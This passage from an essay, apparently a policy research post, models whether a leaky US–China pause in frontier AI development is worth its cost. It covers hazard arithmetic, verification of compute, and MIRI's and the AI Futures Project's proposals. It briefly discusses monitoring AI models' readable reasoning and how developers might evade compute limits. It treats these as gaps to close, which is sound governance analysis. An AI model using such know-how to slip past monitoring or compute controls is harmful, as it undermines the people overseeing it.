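Each further year of the pause is less effective than the last, even with full compliance, because less danger remains to remove, and cheating makes the decline steeper. The third year would barely be worthwhile if everyone complied and the takeoff were certain. With possible cheating, it is not worthwhile at any probability of takeoff. The calculation favors the pause by assuming that an attempt to cheat does no harm if monitoring exposes it, whereas in Gan's game exposure leads to a race.

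A decision-maker should therefore not use the first-year value of f for the whole of a longer pause. The right value also depends on how much monitoring the parties will pay for at the end of the pause, when they need the most monitoring.

### What verification can offer

Better verification would help deter cheating and show when a pause has failed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) begins by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. A statement about what a particular data centre ran last month may be specific enough to verify, whereas a promise to "slow down" is too vague.

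Shih and colleagues discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Oversight can mean inspectors with access to staff and records. A technical proof might confirm facts about a computation without revealing the model, and infrastructure might include monitoring equipment in a data centre. These methods could reduce the conflict between transparency and secrecy that led to Anthropic's redactions. But Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

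Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Leicht says the industry still has to agree on what a "paced" company would be doing. The definition could depend on its models' capabilities, its use of compute or how it divides resources between research and customers. Without that agreement, embedded evaluators might have full access to a company and still not know what counts as a violation.

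IFP's recommendations suggest how much remains to be built. IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, make test hardware available and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends prize competitions and research programmes.

Inspectors can check what happens inside a verifiable data centre, but they cannot rule out an undeclared one elsewhere. IFP therefore also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help, and export officials to track where American chips go. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) considers both unilateral and cooperative methods. An agreement would probably need both, since cooperation gives detailed information about declared sites and intelligence agencies can look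 for undeclared ones.

Gan's game gives rough estimates of how much such improvements help. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by about 13 months. Adding a verified commitment that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader extends it from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries and makes cheating less attractive. The commitment still prolongs the agreement if verifying it raises the total cost of monitoring by less than about 27%.

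The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a much more ambitious scenario. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Both countries declare their compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research transparent.

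If this system worked, the verified slowdown would also let both sides accept less efficient methods for the sake of safety, according to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*. For example, they could ban models that reason in a form people cannot read, and use extra compute to reach the same capability with models whose written reasoning people can monitor. In an unverified pause, each side would worry that the other was secretly using the more efficient method.

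Plan A's transparency depends on monitoring every cluster large enough to be dangerous. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations undermines this condition. If better algorithms make powerful models possible with little compute, publishing those algorithms could help someone who has an unmonitored cluster. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models but not necessarily the strongest ones, which may have used more. Even so, the smallest dangerous cluster will shrink as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to monitor more sites as the pause went on.

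The response window could also shrink considerably over a five-year pause. If compute kept doubling every six months, a developer that had spent half of its compute on research before the pause could regain its original speed with about 0.05% of the compute it had by the end. Counting chips would help only if the count were accurate enough to detect such a small share, or if the agreement also limited how many more chips each country could add.

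## Does weak protection argue against a pause?

A real pause would probably have several defects at once. Some developers would stay out, some who joined would cheat, and those who complied would still be dangerous when they resumed.

### Combining the defects

This example assumes the usual 75% risk of catastrophe in a genuine takeoff, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Developers responsible for 80% of this hazard join a twelve-month pause, but they secretly continue a tenth of their dangerous work and stop only the other nine-tenths. Safety research during the year cuts the later hazard of the paused work to 0.356 of its original level, the figure Gan uses for a year of research at the usual rate.

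| Source of danger | Hazard without a pause | Hazard with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Developers outside the pause | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Secret work by developers who joined | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Work that stops and later resumes | 0.998 | 0.355 |
| Total | 1.386 | 0.743 |

A cumulative hazard of 0.743 gives a 52% risk of catastrophe, so f is 0.30. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, the threshold rises from 5% to 17%.

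If the pause also leads outsiders to speed up, raising their hazard by half, the total hazard is 0.882, the risk is 59%, f is 0.22 and the threshold is 23%. The extra hazard is 14% of the hazard from the work that stopped, which happens to match the average leakage estimate for carbon taxes.

This calculation leaves out the danger from existing models during the pause. That danger is small early in a takeoff, when including Gan's estimate of it would raise the 17% threshold by about half a percentage point. Late in a takeoff, it could outweigh the pause's entire benefit.

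The defects have to be combined as hazards, by multiplying the chances of escaping each danger. On their own, the outsiders would create a 24% risk of catastrophe, the secret work 10% and the resumed work 30%, so the chance of escaping all three is 0.76 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 48%. Adding the risks instead gives 65% and a threshold of 36%, which is far too high because it counts some worlds more than once, such as those in which both an outsider and a cheat would have lost control of their AI.

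The pause removes 46% of the hazard, but it lowers the 75% risk by less than 46%, because in many of the worlds where it prevents one catastrophe, the remaining hazard causes another. Taking 46% off the risk is the opposite mistake. It would leave a risk of 40% and give a threshold of 11%, which makes the pause look too good.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case in which outsiders do not speed up.

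| Change | Risk with pause | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.30 | 17% |
| Every developer joins | 44% | 0.41 | 12% |
| Nobody cheats | 49% | 0.35 | 14% |
| Safety research makes the resumed work completely safe | 32% | 0.57 | 9% |
| Coverage is 50% | 63% | 0.16 | 30% |
| 30% of covered work continues in secret | 59% | 0.22 | 23% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 63% | 0.17 | 30% |
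| Safety research achieves nothing | 75% | 0 | never act |

The share of the hazard that the pause removes is the product of three numbers: the coverage (0.8), the share of covered work that stops (0.9) and the share of later danger that safety research removes (0.644). Raising any of them by a tenth of its value has the same effect, but safety research matters most because its number has the most room to improve, though nobody has measured it.

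Several moderately unfavorable assumptions can weaken the case for a pause more together than any one of them suggests. If outsiders' hazard rises by half and safety research is half as productive, the threshold is 50%. If coverage is also only 50%, the risk with a pause is 77%, so the pause makes the world slightly less safe.

The threshold also depends heavily on the initial risk. For the same value at stake, lowering the initial risk from 75% to 25% raises the threshold from 17% to 35%, and lowering it to 10% raises the threshold to 83%. Much of the disagreement over whether a leaky pause is worthwhile may therefore be about how dangerous a takeoff would be.

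### The argument from leakiness

People who say that a leaky pause is not worth its cost rarely spell out the argument. It seems to need four premises:

1. The pause would avert only a small part of the loss.
2. It would cost about as much as a pause that worked.
3. The only alternative is to carry on as before.
4. A weak pause would not lead to a stronger one.

The conclusion is that developers should carry on. Even if all four premises are true, this follows only when the chance of a genuine takeoff is below the threshold. With f at 0.30, leakiness changes the decision only for probabilities between 5% and 17%. Even a perfect pause would not be worthwhile below 5%, and the leaky pause is worthwhile above 17%.

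### How little protection is too little

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI development to stop, but it is among the harshest critics of partial pauses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country because less cautious developers would otherwise continue. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

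MIRI also thinks that making superintelligence safe could take decades. If so, six months of work removes almost none of the danger, and f is close to zero. This is a coherent case for the first premise, but it depends more on the difficulty of safety research than on the leaks. In the combined example, f stays above the 5% minimum unless coverage falls to about 17% or safety research is only about a seventh as productive as Gan assumes. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the research, or who accepts McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, should expect research to be even less productive than that.

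MIRI makes a separate argument about acceptable risk. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four paths: building the means to halt AI and then using them, an American national project, light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They find the risk unacceptable on every path except the halt. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

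By that standard, a pause that leaves a 52% risk and carrying on at 75% are both failures, so the standard cannot help anyone choose between them. If no global halt is available, the leaky pause still prevents catastrophe in more than a fifth of genuine takeoffs. MIRI's standard counts against a partial pause only if such a pause makes a global halt less likely, which would be a stronger claim than the fourth premise.

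### Handing the lead to less careful developers

Some opponents think f is negative. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump's view that winning the race is what counts. A serious version of the worry, which does not depend on national rivalry, is that if careful developers slow down and careless ones don't, the careless ones will end up with the most capable models.

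Counting developers overstates coverage when only the careful ones join the pause. If four of five developers pause but the fifth is four times as dangerous as each of them, coverage is 50%, and the threshold in the table is 30% instead of 17%.

Outsiders may also become more dangerous as they catch up. In the combined example, the pause reduces total risk unless their hazard rises to about 3.3 times its original level. That increase is large but not absurd, since a domestic risk cap in Gan's two-country model more than tripled the follower's contribution to the risk.

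How rivals react to a pause depends partly on psychology. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled when their rival had just done so, so restraint might encourage some restraint in return. But players who fell behind behaved less safely, so a leader that paused for too long could become reckless once it had lost its lead. A game between pairs of volunteers is weak evidence about companies and governments, but it suggests that it is a mistake to treat outsiders' behaviour as fixed.

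The argument about careless developers is strongest against a long pause by one country or a slowdown concentrated late in a takeoff, and much weaker against a short, early pause by a leader with time to spare.

### What a weak pause costs

A leaky pause can cost less than a complete one, depending on the kind of leak. If developers doing a fifth of the dangerous work openly refuse to pause, the cost might fall from 5 to 4, which would lower the threshold in the combined example from 17% to 13%. Secret work and poor safety research don't lower the public's cost, so the second premise holds for two of the three defects.

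How much customers lose from a pause also depends on its design. Gan estimates their losses under policies that put all compute into safety research for several months and then follow the original development path. At the fitted productivity of safety research, the policy with the smallest loss that meets his limits on monthly risk and delay deprives customers of 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If all spare compute stays on safety research, they lose 13%, including everything they would have received in the first two years. He leaves out other harms to society from delay, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have cured.

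The deaths that earlier cures would have prevented are the main objection to any delay, leaky or not. Supporters of faster development argue that a government harms people when it blocks a cure they would have received. Critics answer that failing to bring a cure sooner is different from causing a disease. The cost–loss rule does not distinguish between the two, so the deaths belong in C on either view.

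Bostrom's figures for people alive today, 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, show how much this could matter. Suppose the leaky pause postpones the launch by a year. In a genuine takeoff, the pause raises their life expectancy from 350 years to 650, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 48%. In a false alarm, where a launch would be safe, the delay reduces it from 1,400 years to 1,366. The threshold is therefore

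34/(34 + 300) = 10%

Even if we count only existing people and expect AI to cure ageing, this leaky pause is worthwhile at fairly low probabilities. But this again depends on how effective safety research is. If a year of research reduced the later hazard by only 3%, the pause would gain people less than three years of life in a genuine takeoff, and it would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 90%.

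Many supporters of a pause think it passes almost any expected-value test once future generations count. In one version of their calculation, superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100, and the delay loses 1% of the value of a good outcome. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.99, or 69% of the full value, compared with 50% for going ahead. On the same figures, raising the chance of success from 50% to only 50.6% would justify the delay, so a very leaky pause would seem to pass too.

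The calculation shows that a small cost can justify weak protection. When C is tiny compared with L, the decision depends almost entirely on whether f is positive. People who fear that a pause would hand the lead to careless developers dispute that it is, and a larger future does not settle the question. If a pause makes catastrophe more likely, counting more future people strengthens the case against it. The calculation also assumes that a pause could last until 2100 and that no other disaster would happen in the meantime. A twelve-month pause with gaps would not provide the 66 years of safety research that the calculation counts.

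### Slowing down instead of stopping

The third premise leaves out the options between a full pause and business as usual. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He instead outlines legislation that combines speed limits on AI self-improvement with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

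The AI Futures Project favours domestic measures even if China does not join, partly because the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That option limits how much the country would lose by starting. A domestic measure is also quicker to set up because no other government has to agree to the auditors. But it can gain only about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades.

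A milder measure can have a lower threshold than a leaky pause. Suppose the milder measure costs 2 and averts a loss of 20, while the pause costs 5 and averts a loss of 30. The milder measure is worthwhile above a probability of 10%, but the pause is better than the milder measure only above 30%, because it averts 10 more for an extra 3. Having a milder option therefore weakens the case for both the pause and doing nothing. At a probability of 20%, someone may be right to reject the leaky pause but would still do better with the milder measure than with no action.

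Slowing down is a milder measure than a pause, but it also faces obstacles. Leicht says in his interview with Singer that even once companies agree on a standard, the government would have to remove legal barriers to their coordination and then bind any companies that defect. Some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating at all. If only the companies that already want to slow down do so, a slowdown can leak as badly as a pause.

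### Whether a weak pause leads to a stronger one

A weak pause may be worth more than the loss it averts directly if it makes a stronger measure more likely. Let N be what the stronger measure would save in a genuine takeoff, after subtracting its own cost. Let d be the amount by which the weak pause raises the chance of getting it. If governments adopt the stronger measure only when the takeoff is genuine, the threshold is

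p* = C/(fL + dN)

Suppose N is 35. If the weak pause raises the chance of the stronger measure by 20 percentage points, dN is 7 and the threshold falls from 17% to 5/37, or about 14%. If the pause lowers the chance by 20 points, the threshold rises to 22%. A pause with f = 0.04 is too weak to justify on its own, but it would have a threshold of 45% if it raised the chance of the stronger measure by 20 points.

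There are several reasons to expect d to be positive. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic limits would give auditors and officials experience, set a precedent and perhaps lead China to adopt similar rules. It recommends pilots now, such as requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research. It also warns that a government that plans to wait until the danger reaches a certain level may never act, because it changes its mind or because the danger has grown further by the time everyone agrees it has reached that level.

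MIRI takes a similar approach, although it insists on a global halt. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their agreement, and Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI on demand, before they decide to use it. Building the switch is an attractive first step for someone who doubts weak pauses, because it raises the f of any later pause without using up a lead.

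There are also reasons to expect d to be negative. A pause that achieves little visible good could exhaust people's patience, as Bostrom fears, or let governments claim that they have dealt with the problem. A unilateral pause that uses up the leader's advantage could remove a rival's reason to negotiate. Other opponents worry instead that a brief pause would become a permanent ban, which would add the value of all the lost benefits to C.

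The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could support either the view that weak protection is a stepping stone to stronger rules or the view that it is a substitute for them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, signatories including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI agreed to several layers of controls and audits, and the government was considering making the accord legally binding. Amodei cites it as support for embedded evaluators. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord will have been a stepping stone if it becomes binding and grows stricter, but a substitute if companies use it to argue against further rules.

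For a unilateral pause, it is useful to compare its effect if a wider agreement follows with its effect if none does. If the pause is harmless alone, it needs only a small chance of leading to something better, but if it makes the world less safe when no agreement follows, it needs a much larger chance. If such a harmful pause had an f of −0.1 and N were again 35, it would have to raise the chance of the stronger measure by 43 percentage points to be worth a cost of 5, even if takeoff were certain.

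### Raising effectiveness instead of the threshold

A decision-maker who expects a pause to leak can respond by demanding stronger evidence of a takeoff, or by spending more to make the pause work. Demanding stronger evidence avoids some needless pauses but does nothing to improve a needed one. It also takes time, during which the danger may grow. Spending x more to raise effectiveness from f1 to f2 is worthwhile for someone who is going to pause anyway if

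p(f2 − f1)L > x

The table starts from the worse version of the combined example, in which outsiders' hazard rises by half and the threshold is 23%, and shows what three additions could achieve. The effects of security and of a deal are illustrative assumptions, and the thresholds leave out the cost of the additions.

| Addition to the pause | Assumed effect | f | Threshold | Most worth spending on it at p = 20% |
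|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.22 | 23% | – |
| More safety research | Later hazard of resumed work falls to 0.107 of its level | 0.37 | 13% | 3.1 |
| Better security | Outsiders' hazard does not rise | 0.30 | 17% | 1.6 |
| A reciprocal deal | Coverage rises to 95%, but 20% of covered work continues in secret | 0.30 | 17% | 1.7 |
| All three | All of the above | 0.52 | 10% | 6.0 |

At a 20% chance of a genuine takeoff, the expected expense is 20.6 for the pause alone and 20 for carrying on, so a decision-maker who only adjusts the threshold would carry on. Adding more safety research to the pause, at a cost of 1, would lower its expected expense to 18.5. Weak protection is therefore a reason to change the pause here, and rejecting the pause would be a mistake.

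Using research compute for safety rather than for customers changes the threshold in the table more than security or a deal does, and it does not require a rival's consent. The figure of 0.107 comes from Gan's estimate that moving this compute to safety makes learning 2.16 times as fast. The choice would make little difference to someone who thinks that safety research achieves almost nothing.

Regulators would still have to make sure that companies use the compute for safety. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share as low as 5%, which would do little harm even if companies diverted all of it to capability research, and raising it to about 25% once the rules work. It also proposes closing a loophole in compute limits that favour customers. A company could get an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers'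 use of the models. Its rules would ban both practices.

Security limits what outsiders gain from the developers that pause. It includes protecting models from theft and distillation, and it can extend to hardware. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Restricting remote access would also close one way a company could evade a domestic pause. But such controls may make a reciprocal deal harder to reach.

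A deal turns an outsider that openly continues its work into a participant that may cheat. In the table, this lowers the threshold only to 17%, because a fifth of the covered work continues in secret. If inspectors held that share to 10%, the threshold would be 14%. Much of a deal's value therefore comes from checking compliance. Gan points out that rivals have agreed to verifiable terms before, in the limits on American and Soviet nuclear arms and in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

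Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal, then give up throttling in exchange for pacing. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some support to their first claim. A mutual moratorium in the model is stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner of a race gains a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, since neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Promising to share AI's benefits might therefore help secure a deal more than threats alone would.

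MIRI's proposal shows how far a government could go to raise f. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, which is a hundred times that limit. Authorities would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

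Such an agreement would close many of the gaps in the combined example, but it would cost far more than 5. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian control, though they think the present course poses a greater danger of such control. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a contribution to a 2023 debate, warns that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

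Strengthening a pause can therefore raise its threshold if the cost grows faster than the protection. Raising f from 0.30 to 0.90 triples the loss averted, so the stronger pause has a lower threshold only if it costs less than 15. At a 20% chance of a genuine takeoff, the stronger pause is better than the leaky one only if it costs less than 17, and better than doing nothing only if it costs less than 18.
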